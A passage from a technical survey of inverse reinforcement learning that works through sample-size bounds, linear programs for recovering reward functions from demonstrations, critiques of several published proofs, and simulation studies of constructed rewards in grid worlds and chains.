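The fraction is measured under the distribution that generated the sample. For 50 unknowns, η = 0.01 and β = one in a million, N is about 12,800. N doesn't depend on the total number of constraints, so it can be finite even when there are infinitely many. It grows linearly with the number of unknowns and with 1/η, but only logarithmically with 1/β.

A small fraction of violated constraints could still include one that fails badly, and a policy can exploit it by repeatedly returning to the state where that constraint applies. It helps that Kamoutsi and colleagues assume costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, which means they can't change faster than a fixed rate. If the weights are bounded and the basis functions are also smooth, the slack can't change faster than some rate L either.

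To see how this limits the largest violation, suppose states and actions together form a cube with sides of length 1 in D dimensions, and we sample uniformly. If some inequality fails by more than h, all those within distance h/L of it fail too, with distance measured along the coordinate that differs most. Even in a corner of the cube, these make up at least a fraction (h/L)^D of the total. So if we choose η = (h/L)^D, no violation can exceed h, except with probability β. The sample size becomes

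```
N = 2 × (L/h)^D × [d + ln(1/β)]
```

With L = 1, h = 0.1 and the same d and β as before, the sample sizes are:

| Dimensions of state and action together | Sampled constraints |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12,800 |
| 4 | 1.28 million |
| 6 | 128 million |

This simple argument gives a sufficient sample size, which grows by a factor of 2^D each time the permitted violation is halved. Structured environments may need far fewer constraints.

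The permitted violation h may have to be very small. The policy can fall short of the optimum by up to h/(1 − γ) when the duality gap is zero, according to the error bound given earlier. At γ = 0.9, this is 10h. To keep the shortfall within 0.1, Alice needs h = 0.01, which in two dimensions raises the sample size from 12,800 to 1.28 million. These sample sizes also assume that she can calculate the expected next value in each sampled inequality exactly.

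## Statistical bounds: when the policy and environment are known only from data

So far, the transition probabilities and the target policy have been known exactly. An observer usually has to estimate both from a limited record of the demonstrator's actions and what happened after them. Every coefficient in the linear program is then an estimate, so a reward that satisfies the estimated constraints may violate the true ones.

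Alice knows her own policy, and her reward of 0 and −1 doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so she needs data only when her reward must take a restricted form, such as depending on the state alone.

### Sampled trajectories and linear features

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper includes a linear program for an observer who knows the policy only from recorded trajectories. As in Abbeel and Ng's later method, the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, but each weight must lie between −1 and 1. The observer estimates each policy's discounted feature totals by averaging over trajectories, and the weighted sum of these totals estimates the policy's value at the start state. The observer doesn't need the transition probabilities but does need a simulator to run other policies.

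Like Abbeel and Ng's, the method compares the expert with a growing list of candidate policies, adding an optimal policy for each new reward. If x_i is the expert's estimated value minus that of candidate i, the program is

```
maximize    p(x_1) + … + p(x_k)
subject to  every weight lies between −1 and 1

where p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0
```

The problem stays linear because p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, so we can replace p(x) with a variable t that must be at most x and at most 2x.

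In Example B, suppose the features indicate the two states, the recordings last 20 steps and the first candidate is "stay, stay". The expert's lead is then 7.78(y − x) instead of the exact 9(y − x), because the recordings stop early. The program still returns x = −1 and y = 1, which make the expert's policy optimal.

The program penalizes violated comparisons rather than forbidding them, because the estimates are noisy and the features may be too crude to express the true reward. Violations count double, so a gain in one comparison must be at least twice the loss in another to offset it. Suppose there is a single weight w, capped at 1, and the expert's leads over two candidates are 3w and −2w. Without the doubling, the objective is w, so the program returns w = 1, even though the expert then has a lower value than the second candidate. With the doubling, w = 1 scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the program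 returns w = 0. If the leads were 5w and −2w, it would still return w = 1. The factor of 2 is a heuristic, and no theorem relates the number of trajectories to the quality of the reward.

### How a strict margin absorbs estimation error

Komanduru and Honorio prove such a theorem for a simpler case, in which the policy is known, the reward depends only on the state and only the transition probabilities are estimated. They use the fixed margin from an earlier section with estimated gaps:

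```
minimize    sum over s of |R(s)|
subject to  estimated gap(s, a) ≥ 1    for every s and every a other than π(s)
```

Let β be the largest margin that any reward achieves under the true transitions when the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. If β is positive, every estimated coefficient in the gaps is within ε of the true one, and ε is at most β/2, then the solution makes the policy optimal in the true environment.

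The proof starts by dividing the reward that achieves β by β − ε, which makes all its estimated gaps at least 1. The sum of absolute entries in the program's solution is no larger than in this reward, so it is at most 1/(β − ε). Replacing the estimated coefficients with the true ones then changes each of the solution's gaps by at most ε/(β − ε). This change is at most 1 when ε ≤ β/2, so the true gaps can't be negative. In Example B, β is 1, so the coefficients −1 and 1 could each be off by 0.5.

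For n states and k actions, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

```
m = [64 / (α β²)] × [((n − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² × ln(4nk/δ)
```

where α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the start. Komanduru and Honorio summarize this as order n² log(nk). But their proof has a single action reach all n states, so α can't exceed 1/n, and the bound really grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk). It is also very sensitive to discounting. With 20 states, 3 actions, β = 1, α = 1/20 and δ = 0.05, it asks for 19 million samples at γ = 0.5 and 36 billion at γ = 0.9. These numbers are sufficient, and far fewer samples may do.

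The observer rarely knows β, but can check the solution afterwards. If the sample is large enough to guarantee coefficient errors of at most ε, and the absolute values of the solution's entries sum to at most 1/ε, then the true gaps are non-negative. When β = 0, as for "stay, stay" in Example B, no finite sample gives a guarantee.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

An observer can estimate the entire feasible set of rewards instead of choosing one. The 2021 paper by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues began this line of work with a generative model, an oracle that the observer can query at any state and action. Each query returns a random next state and an action sampled from the expert. The observer treats the sample frequencies as the true probabilities and writes down the resulting feasible set.

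Metelli and colleagues (2023) use the Hausdorff distance to judge the estimate. For each reward in one set, we find the nearest reward in the other, measuring distance as the largest difference between entries. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, taken in both directions. Lindner and colleagues compare the two directions to recall and precision. An estimate containing only the zero reward has perfect precision, because zero is feasible, but it misses every other feasible reward.

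The explicit formula from an earlier section shows how errors in the estimated transition probabilities affect the reward. If we keep V and the penalties and replace only the transition probabilities with their estimates, we get a reward that is feasible for the estimated problem. With V(s0) = 10, V(s1) = 0 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in a transition probability changes the reward by 0.09.

Since the formula depends only on which actions the expert takes, one query per state is enough for a deterministic expert. If the expert randomizes and the sample misses a rare action, the estimated set includes rewards that penalize that action, so it is too large.

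The new reward may fall slightly outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. If no entry changed by more than ρ, dividing the new reward by 1 + ρ brings it back into range and keeps it feasible. The result is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ) from the original reward. The 2023 paper's continuity theorem has this form, where ρ combines the errors in the transitions and in the set of actions used, each multiplied by the number of steps remaining.

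For tasks of H steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method needs a number of queries of order

```
(H³ |S||A| / ε²) × [ln(1/δ) + |S|]
```

to get within Hausdorff distance ε with probability 1 − δ. Querying every state, action and step equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. With H = 10, 20 states, 3 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 138 million before constants. The second factor of |S| arises because the estimate must be accurate for every possible V at once, which requires learning each next-state distribution as a whole.

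Lindner and colleagues instead measure error by how well a policy trained on the recovered reward performs, since an error in a state that is hard to reach does little harm. Their bound for uniform sampling is of order H⁵ |S||A| / ε² for rewards of fixed size, without the second factor of |S|. But their confidence intervals are wide enough only for one fixed V. To cover all V at once, the intervals would need to be wider by a factor of roughly √|S|, which would multiply the number of samples by about |S|.

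Lindner and colleagues also do without the oracle. Their method, AceIRL, starts each episode in s0 and has to reach a state to collect data there. Before each batch of episodes, it solves a convex program for an exploration policy that focuses on the largest remaining uncertainty about the reward, among policies that could still be optimal. They prove that AceIRL's sample complexity matches the order of their generative-model bound in the worst case and can be lower when the expert's actions are clearly better than the alternatives.

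The continuity theorem fails for restricted rewards. Suppose the expert's action leads to state s+ with probability 0.501 and otherwise to s−, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. A state-only reward must then give s+ at least as much as s−. If the observer estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, the inequality reverses. A reward of 1 in s+ and −1 in s− is feasible under the true probabilities, but the nearest reward in the estimated set is zero in both states, a distance of 1. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that the distance need not shrink as the estimation error does. They give other such examples for rewards that must stay the same at every step and for rewards with a required margin.

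Komanduru and Honorio's β is only 0.001 here, so their analysis would require coefficient errors below 0.0005. Their assumption excludes the unstable cases, and they seek a single working reward instead of the full set.

### A linear program for recorded trajectories

Often the observer has only N recorded trajectories, each H steps long, and can't query the policy or the environment. Kim and colleagues (2024) adapt the duality conditions to this case. The observer estimates the expert's occupancy of each state-action pair, d(s, a), and of each transition, d(s, a, s'), by averaging discounted counts. Both occupancies include the factor 1 − γ, which makes their exact values sum to 1.

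Multiplying each Bellman inequality by d(s, a) replaces P(s' | s, a) with d(s, a, s'), so the observer never divides by a small count. For a single start state, and with Kim and colleagues' suggested measure of flow error, the program is equivalent to

```
find        R and v
subject to  d(s, a) [v(s) − R(s, a)] ≥ γ × [sum over s' of d(s, a, s') v(s')]
            for every observed pair
            (1 − γ) v(s0) + ε_x × [largest |v(s)|] − [sum over (s, a) of d(s, a) R(s, a)] ≤ ε_g
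            −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1
```

With estimated transitions, the occupancy measures of real policies no longer satisfy the flow conservation equalities exactly, so Kim and colleagues allow absolute errors totaling at most ε_x. In the dual program, this relaxation becomes a penalty on large state values. They represent this penalty with 2^|S| extra unknowns, but one unknown for the largest |v(s)| is enough.

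The number ε_g is the allowed duality gap. Kim and colleagues note that a smaller ε_g brings the expert closer to optimal under the recovered rewards, but too small a value leads to degenerate solutions. We can make this precise by adding up the Bellman inequalities over all observed pairs. Almost everything cancels, leaving the requirement that ε_x times the largest |v(s)| be at most ε_g, apart from a small term due to the recordings' finite length. At ε_g = 0, with ε_x set as they recommend, only the zero reward remains. Allowing state values as large as 1/(1 − γ) requires an ε_g of about ε_x/(1 − γ).

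The guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no policy in a certain comparison group beats the expert by more than ε under the recovered reward, where

```
ε = ε_g + (1 + B) γ^H + (1 − γ^H) √[(2/N) ln(1/δ)]
        + B (1 − γ^H) √[(2|S||A|/N) ln(2/δ)]
```

This gives the paper's rate of order √(|S||A|/N). B is the constant in the coverage condition, which limits the group to policies whose occupancy of each state-action pair is at most B times the expert's. With 20 states, 3 actions, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, reducing the last term to 0.1 takes about 4.4 million trajectories. At γ = 0.9, this corresponds to a difference of 1 in unscaled start-state value.

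Kim and colleagues state that the group includes every policy once B reaches the inverse of the expert's smallest positive occupancy. This is false for policies that use state-action pairs the expert never visits. Suppose there is one state, and the expert always takes a1. The program sets the reward of the unobserved action a2 to 0. It also allows a reward of −1 for a1 if ε_g is at least ε_x/(1 − γ), which can hold even as ε_g and ε_x shrink to zero. Taking a2 then beats the expert by 1, however many trajectories there are. The proof works for policies that use only pairs the expert visits. But if the expert is deterministic, all such policies have the same occupancy measure as the expert, so the guarantee compares the expert only with itself.

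For every unobserved state-action pair, the observer can pessimistically set R(s, a) to at most v(s) − γ max v(s′), where the maximum is over all states s′. The Bellman inequality then holds for that pair whatever its transition probabilities are, though the reward may need rescaling to fit its bounds.

The proof also has a smaller gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is from its expectation, as if the reward did not depend on the data. But the program computes the reward from the data, so the bound has to hold for all rewards at once. Proving it for the 2^(|S||A|) rewards whose entries are each 1 or −1 is enough, and this changes the constants but not the rate.

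Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, build pessimism into their method by lowering the reward of state-action pairs that the data cover poorly. They prove guarantees for both recorded data and active exploration, and their lower bounds show that the sample sizes are nearly the smallest possible. Kim and colleagues object that the penalty is nonlinear and makes the set of recovered rewards non-convex, so a linear program can't search it or combine it with other constraints.

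Some selection rules need far less data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* reduces estimating the centroid reward described earlier to finding which states a deterministic expert visits and which actions it takes there. If the expert visits 20 states and each appears in at least 1% of trajectories, about 600 trajectories will include all of them with probability 95%. The paper shows that every reachable state has some chance of appearing in a trajectory with at least as many steps as there are states.

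### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

All these sample sizes grow with the number of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in a linear Markov decision process, where a short list of d known features determines both the rewards and the transition probabilities, so the learner estimates d numbers at a time instead of one per state. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) argues that this structure doesn't remove the growth when estimating the feasible set, and *Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, extends the argument to imperfect experts.

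The proof uses a task with one step, S possible states and two actions. The only feature is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, so a1 earns θ in every state and a2 earns 0. If the expert always takes a1, the feasible values of θ run from 0 to 1. If the expert takes a2 in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so only θ = 0 is feasible. An observer who has seen a1 in every state but one can't tell which set is right, so at least S queries are necessary even though the reward has only one unknown parameter.

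The objection applies to experts whose policy is unknown. It doesn't affect Alice, because when the policy is known everywhere, an algorithm from Lazzati and colleagues for linear environments needs a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states.

The example also shows that a small error by the expert can rule out many rewards. If all million states are equally likely, an expert who errs in one of them loses only a millionth of θ, yet this excludes every θ above 0. *Reward Compatibility* therefore replaces the question of whether a reward is feasible with a score, the optimal start-state value under the reward minus the expert's value. Suppose an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a score of 0.01. If the muffin's reward is 0 instead, the score is 1. Neither reward is feasible,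 but the muffin is nearly optimal under the first.

In a known environment, this score is the duality gap at the best choice of v, so "score at most Δ" is a linear constraint of the kind that Kim and colleagues relax with ε_g. What changes is the task: the algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one reward at a time and decides whether its score is below a threshold. It averages the expert's returns over recorded trajectories, and it estimates the optimal value from exploration data collected so as to be useful for any reward. To get every score within ε, the exploration requires the following numbers of episodes, up to logarithmic factors:

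| Environment | Order of the sample size |
|---|---|
| Finite table of states and actions | H³ \|S\|\|A\| (\|S\| + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Linear, with d features | H⁵ d (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |

The number of states no longer appears in the second row. If the observer accepts rewards whose estimated score is at most Δ + ε, they accept every reward whose true score is at most Δ and none whose true score is above Δ + 2ε.

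Lazzati and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can output an infinite set of rewards. This objection is weak for small environments, because a finite list of inequalities describes the set and a linear program can search it. But the score still needs a normalization and a rule for choosing a reward, because halving any reward halves its score and the zero reward gets the best possible score, 0.

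Watching experts in several environments gives more information. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for one reward that minimizes the sum of the experts' shortfalls, and shows that any method with guarantees for the forward problem yields one with guarantees for this inverse problem. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cycle through the available environments to get a first estimate, then collect further demonstrations in those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Their guarantee covers transfer to any transition probabilities, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

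### Imperfect demonstrators beside an optimal one

Several people may demonstrate the same task with different levels of skill. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can record professionals, test drivers and juniors. They assume that one expert is optimal and that the value of each other expert i is known to be at most ξ_i below the optimal expert's from every state.

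By the gap formula, a demonstrator's shortfall is the sum of the penalties ζ(s, a) on the pairs it uses, weighted by its discounted visits. Each imperfect demonstrator therefore adds linear constraints to the explicit formula for the feasible set:

```
sum over (s, a) of [visits of demonstrator i to (s, a) from s'] × ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ_i
for every starting state s'
```

In Example A, suppose policy 11 is optimal and someone who follows policy 12 is known to lose at most 1. Starting from s1, policy 12 takes a2 in s1 a discounted total of 5.263 times, so g1 is at most 1/5.263 = 0.19. An observer could not infer this bound from an optimal expert's behaviour alone. The constraint gives no information about g0, since policy 12 agrees with policy 11 in s0.

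Poiani and colleagues show that such constraints can shrink the feasible set considerably when a demonstrator behaves differently from the optimal expert but performs almost as well. But the constraints only put upper limits on the penalties, so the zero reward and all other ties remain feasible. The observer therefore still needs a margin or a selection rule.

With a generative model, learning from several demonstrators is at least as hard as learning from one expert, and rare actions can make it harder. Suppose a demonstrator visits a state once, takes a bad action there with probability 1%, and has an expected loss of at most 0.005. The penalty on that action is then at most 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, but an observer who estimates the probability as 2% would set the limit at 0.25. The lower bound on the number of samples therefore grows as the demonstrators' action probabilities fall. Uniform sampling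 matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when every ξ_i is no larger than the smallest of these probabilities.

### No optimal demonstrator

In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. Each of K demonstrators has an occupancy measure d_k, scaled to sum to 1, and a declared bound ε_k on how far it falls short of the optimum. The feasible set contains every reward with non-negative entries summing to 1 under which all K demonstrators stay within their bounds:

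```
R(D) = all R such that, for every k,
       [largest R · d over all policies] − R · d_k ≤ ε_k
```

This is an intersection of sets, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any of the rewards the observer hopes to recover.

They prove that the set becomes strictly smaller if the newcomer's bound is below α/|Z|, where Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the newcomer's occupancy outside Z. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses the reward that is 1/|Z| on every pair in Z and 0 elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator earns the maximum, 1/|Z|, so this reward was feasible before the newcomer joined. The newcomer falls short of the maximum by α/|Z|, so any smaller bound excludes the reward. In Example A, if policy 11 came first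 and policy 12 joins, α is 0.474 and |Z| is 2, so any bound below 0.237 shrinks the set.

To measure recovery, Kim and colleagues consider the truly optimal policy, with occupancy measure d*, and take its largest shortfall under any reward that remains feasible. Their first theorem bounds this gap by

```
smallest value of  |d − d*| + ε   over all mixtures (d, ε) of the pairs (d_k, ε_k)
```

where |d − d*| is the sum of absolute differences. If some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average bound, every remaining reward makes the optimal policy nearly optimal. The proof is short: the mixture falls short by at most ε, and exchanging d for d* changes the value by at most the difference between them, since no reward exceeds 1. Because both occupancy measures sum to 1, half that difference is enough.

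The second theorem is meant for demonstrators who together cover the task although none is close to optimal. It says the gap is at most δ if, for every reward r under which d* falls short by more than δ, there are a reward r' that makes d* optimal and a demonstrator k such that

```
(r − r') · (d* − d_k) > 0
the shortfall of d_k under r' lies between ε_k − δ and ε_k
```

Demonstrator k's shortfall under r' is close to its bound, and d* outperforms k by even more under r. Under r, k's shortfall is this gap plus the shortfall of d*. The sum exceeds k's bound, so r is not feasible.

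The condition is hard to satisfy. Since r' makes d* optimal, d* earns at least as much as every demonstrator under r', so the condition requires d* to strictly beat some demonstrator under r. But if r rewards only a state-action pair that the optimal policy never uses, d* earns 0 and can't beat any demonstrator. In Example A, with policy 11 optimal, a reward of 1 for a2 in s0 gives that policy a shortfall of 0.526. The theorem therefore applies only for δ of at least 0.526, which is the most any policy can earn under these rewards. The proof still works if we replace "> 0" with "> δ minus the shortfall of d* under r", which allows d* to trail demonstrator k by a limited amount.

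Good recovery from complementary demonstrators is still possible. Suppose policies 12 and 21 in Example A each have a gap of at most 0.05. Then choosing a1 in s0 increases the gap by at most 0.05, from the bound on policy 12, and the same holds for a1 in s1, from the bound on policy 21. Policy 11 makes both choices, so its gap is at most 0.1. The first theorem gives a bound of 0.997, or 0.524 with the halved distance.

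The demonstrators must also cover the pairs that the optimal policy visits. If the optimal policy places a share α* of its occupancy on pairs that no demonstrator visits, the reward of 1/|Z| on visited pairs stays feasible. The gap is then at least α*/|Z|, however good the declared bounds are.

The method requires the observer to know the bounds ε_k, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation. Overly large bounds exclude almost no rewards, and overly small ones can exclude the true reward. If Example A's true reward is 0.5 for a1 in each state, policies 12 and 21 fall short of optimal by 0.237 and 0.263, so setting both bounds to 0.05 excludes that reward. The basic program remains feasible even then, because the constant reward satisfies every bound. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring constraint violations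 and performance on validation data. In the basic program, only the validation data can reveal that a bound is too small.

Both recovery theorems assume exact occupancy measures. With recorded trajectories, the observer also has to widen each ε_k to allow for sampling error, which weakens the constraints further.

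## Simulations: how the constructed rewards perform

Researchers have used simulations to study how Bob learns, which the proofs don't cover, and the statistical bounds, which often require more data than is available. Most of these simulations use environments with at most a few hundred states. Simulations aren't needed to check whether a reward makes a policy optimal, because the linear programs determine that.

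### Ng and Russell's tests

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell tested their three algorithms on small problems. Shaz-5 describes and repeats the tests in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. In the first, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in a random direction. Shaz-5 recovered a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy.

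In the second test, a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state is its position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 per step until it arrives. The candidate rewards are weighted sums of 26 bell-shaped functions of position, so the program solves for only 26 weights. The reward it found captured the structure of the true reward. The third test uses recorded trajectories in a continuous version of the grid, where the agent moves 0.2 at a time with some noise. The true reward is 1 in a corner square and 0 elsewhere, and the solutions were reasonable.

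These tests suit Ng and Russell's selection rule, which favours rewards with few nonzero entries. According to The Gradient, the true reward in their grid is nonzero in only one state, and the recovered reward becomes simpler as the penalty λ increases. If the true reward had been spread over many states, the same program could have returned a reward quite different from it.

### How many random sets are realizable

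Abel and colleagues estimated how often a random acceptable set has a suitable Markov reward. For each data point, they drew 200 sets and ran Algorithm 1 on each. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied, one at a time, the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set, and its "spread", meaning how much its policies differ from one another.

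In nearly every setting, some sets were not realizable. The realizable share fell as the sets grew larger or more spread out. More sets passed the range test than the equal test. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they sampled.

The allowed-actions condition and the connectivity test from the earlier sections predict much of this without a simulation. Suppose every policy reaches every state, as it does when all transition probabilities are positive. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each has 8 neighbours that differ from it in one state. A set of two is realizable exactly when its members are neighbours, so the share is 8 out of 80, or 10%. For uniformly drawn sets the predictions are:

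| Policies in the set | Equal realization | Range realization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.13% | at most 2.4% |

The 2.4% is exact when actions don't affect where the agent goes. In a sample of 200 sets of three, we would expect at most about five successes under the range standard and usually none under the equal standard.

The effect of spread can also be predicted. Abel and colleagues vary a set's spread by starting from one policy and, with probability θ in each state, replacing its action with a random one. If the replacement can be any of the three actions and the set has two policies, the share of sets that are realizable should fall from 100% at θ = 0 to 59% at θ = 0.5 and 11% at θ = 1.

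One reported result, a gap between the two standards at the default set size of two, is harder to reconcile with the theory. With three actions, the standards agree on every set of two policies, in any environment. If the policies differ in two or more states, the set is disconnected and fails both tests. If they differ in only one state, the set passes both tests unless one of the policies never reaches some state, in which case a bad policy has the same value and the set fails both. The standards should therefore differ only on larger sets. A gap at the default size would have to come from the solver's numerical tolerance or from a different way of drawing the sets. The appendix describes two ways, one with sets of two and one with sizes drawn at random.

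Abel and colleagues take the low shares as evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to manufactured examples. That is right for randomly drawn sets of policies, but designers don't choose their tasks at random. A Markov reward can always express a task such as "never take these actions", however many policies the task accepts. The simulation measures how rare expressible sets are among all sets, not how often a real designer would choose a task that no Markov reward can express.

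### Learning under a constructed reward

The second study by Abel and colleagues uses Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate of every action value and adjusts it after each step:

```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × (largest Q at the next state) − Q(s, a)]
```

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.1. The environment is the 4-by-3 grid world from the first section, with a 35% chance that a move slips sideways. The agent took a random action 20% of the time to explore. Each run had 250 episodes of 10 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

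The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, both choose to move at right angles to the direction of progress, so the agent advances only when it slips. One group of agents learned from a reward that the linear program had constructed for this set, and the other learned from the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire.

Agents with the constructed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy, while the score under the usual reward levelled off slightly lower. The score measures how closely the agent's current best policy matches one of the two acceptable policies in the states it would visit. The usual reward favours somewhat less cautious behaviour, so an agent that had learned the usual task perfectly would still have lost points. Abel and colleagues say that neither reward is necessarily better, since the two convey different objectives. The experiment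 confirms that Q-learning can find a policy the program was set up to make optimal. Testing whether a constructed reward speeds up learning would require comparing two rewards with the same optimal policy.

### A program for faster learning

Sowerby and colleagues made that comparison. They fixed a target policy and counted the time steps at which the agent's preferred action matched it. They first drew about 10 million random state rewards for the grid world, this time with a 20% chance of slipping. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the target optimal, and Q-learning's speed varied widely among those.

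The fast ones tended to have a low "subjective discount". This is the smallest discount factor γ̃ such that the target stays optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the environment's own γ. If it is low, an agent can find the right action without looking far ahead. The program looks for such a reward while also keeping the action gap large, which is the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up:

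```
maximize    δ
subject to  Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ    with discount factor γ
            Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ    with discount factor γ̃
            −1 ≤ R(i) ≤ 1               for every feature i

for every state s and every action a other than π(s)
```

Q is the target policy's action value, which is linear in R at either discount factor. A search then lowers γ̃ as far as possible. Sowerby and colleagues require δ to be at least 0.01 so that it doesn't shrink to zero during the search.

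The program checks only the two ends of the range of discount factors, so it can accept a reward that fails in between. For example, if the target earns 0.18, 0 and 1 on three successive steps and the alternative earns 0, 0.9 and 0, the target is better at discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 but slightly worse at 0.5. This does no harm in the simulations, because the agent always learns with γ itself.

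In the grid world, the program assigned −0.0223 per step, +0.6119 at the goal and −1 in the lava, compared with −0.04, +1 and −1 in the textbook reward. Over 100,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs, the agent preferred the correct action 88,364 times under the program's reward and 83,666 times under the textbook one, so it was wrong about 29% less often under the program's reward. Learning was fastest at an intermediate value of γ̃ rather than the lowest possible one. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a kind of regularization.

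Their other test is a chain of 60 states in which the agent starts at the left end and must walk right to the goal, with γ = 0.95:

| Reward | Smallest action gap at γ = 0.95 | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 | none |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal (the program's choice) | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |
| As above, but −0.7 at each of 19 subgoals | 0.0041 | 0.9510 |
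| The program's own reward for each subgoal | at least 0.01 | 0.8232 |
| The program's own reward for each state | at least 0.01 | 0.2128 |

Both rewards with a step penalty but no subgoals led to much faster learning than the goal reward alone. Compared with having no subgoals, equal subgoal rewards of −0.7 slowed learning, while the program's subgoal rewards, which rise towards the goal, sped it up. When every state had its own reward, the program's rewards did far better than a set with an action gap near zero.

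The first two rows don't show that a larger action gap causes faster learning. A state k steps from the goal has value 0.95^k under the goal reward and 20 × 0.95^k − 20 under the step penalty. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would make the gaps under the two rewards identical, but Q-learning from initial estimates of zero would behave exactly as before, because every estimate would be 20 times larger. The shift by −20 helps because it makes the initial estimates too optimistic, so the agent keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons that gives this explanation. With a goal reward, the learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states, while with a step penalty it grows at most in proportion to |A||S|².

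A reward that depends on the action would outperform every reward in the table. Under the earlier reward of 0 for the target's actions and −1 for all others, the estimates for the target's actions stay at 0, and the estimate for each wrong action falls below 0 the first time the agent tries it. On the chain, the agent could therefore prefer a wrong action at most 59 times. Sowerby and colleagues exclude such rewards by letting the reward depend only on the state. Learning speed partly measures how directly a reward specifies the policy, which the designer had to know already.

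Both groups also constructed and tested each reward in the same environment, with an exact table of transitions, so their experiments don't test what happens when the table is slightly wrong. The chain suggests that a small error can matter. The reported subjective discount for equal subgoals is 0.9510, higher than the environment's 0.95, so at 0.95 this reward's smallest gap is 0.0041 instead of the required 0.01. At 0.949 the gap is negative, and an agent at the first subgoal does better by stepping back and forth forever than by walking to the goal.

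### Rewards estimated from an almost random expert

In the remaining experiments, the observer has only recordings. Kim and colleagues (2024) generated random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In every state, the true reward is 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. The "expert" takes the better action only 52% of the time. The observer sees trajectories of 20 steps, two thirds from the expert and one third from a uniformly random policy. In the basic version, the linear program chooses the reward that maximizes the gap between the expert and the random policy.

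The error is the difference between the occupancy measure that is optimal under the recovered reward and the truly optimal one, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each sample size was tested in 200 experiments. The linear program generally had a lower error than a maximum-likelihood method, which looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under an assumed model of choice. A tighter limit on the duality gap worked better than a looser one. Replacing the random-policy baseline with human-style comparisons of trajectories helped further, especially when the comparisons also included how much better one trajectory was.

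The task is statistically hard. On the scale where occupancies sum to 1, the expert earns 0.952 and the random policy 0.95. Telling 52% from 50% in a given state by even one standard error takes about 625 visits, or roughly 300 expert trajectories. But the first action is better in every state regardless of the transitions, so the task requires no planning, and a method that handles delayed consequences badly could still do well.

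The program's limits also exclude the true reward. Under that reward, the expert falls 0.048 short of the optimum, while the looser of the two basic limits is only 0.01/√N for N trajectories. The limits can still allow a reward of the same shape in which the two actions differ by at most about 0.02/√N. This reward has the same optimal policy, so the change of scale doesn't matter to an observer who wants only the policy.

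The experiment doesn't test the guarantee described in the previous section. With Kim and colleagues' setting of B = 100 and 20-step trajectories, one term of the error bound, (1 + B)γ^H, is 36. Two policies can differ in value by at most 2 on this scale, so the bound is true but uninformative at every sample size, and the program performed better than the bound guarantees.

In a separate comparison using only human-style feedback, the linear program's error fell faster than that of a pessimistic maximum-likelihood method. The simulated evaluators always preferred the trajectory with the higher return. This favors the linear program, because the comparisons never contradict each other, and it violates the maximum-likelihood method's assumption that evaluators sometimes choose the worse option at random.

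### Many imperfect demonstrators

In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested the approach that doesn't need an optimal demonstrator. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which carries the agent from one cell to another. In the first case, the demonstrators are increasingly skilled. The first knows one portal, the second knows two, and the last knows all 20. In the second case, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. Demonstrators move as if the portals they don't know weren't there.

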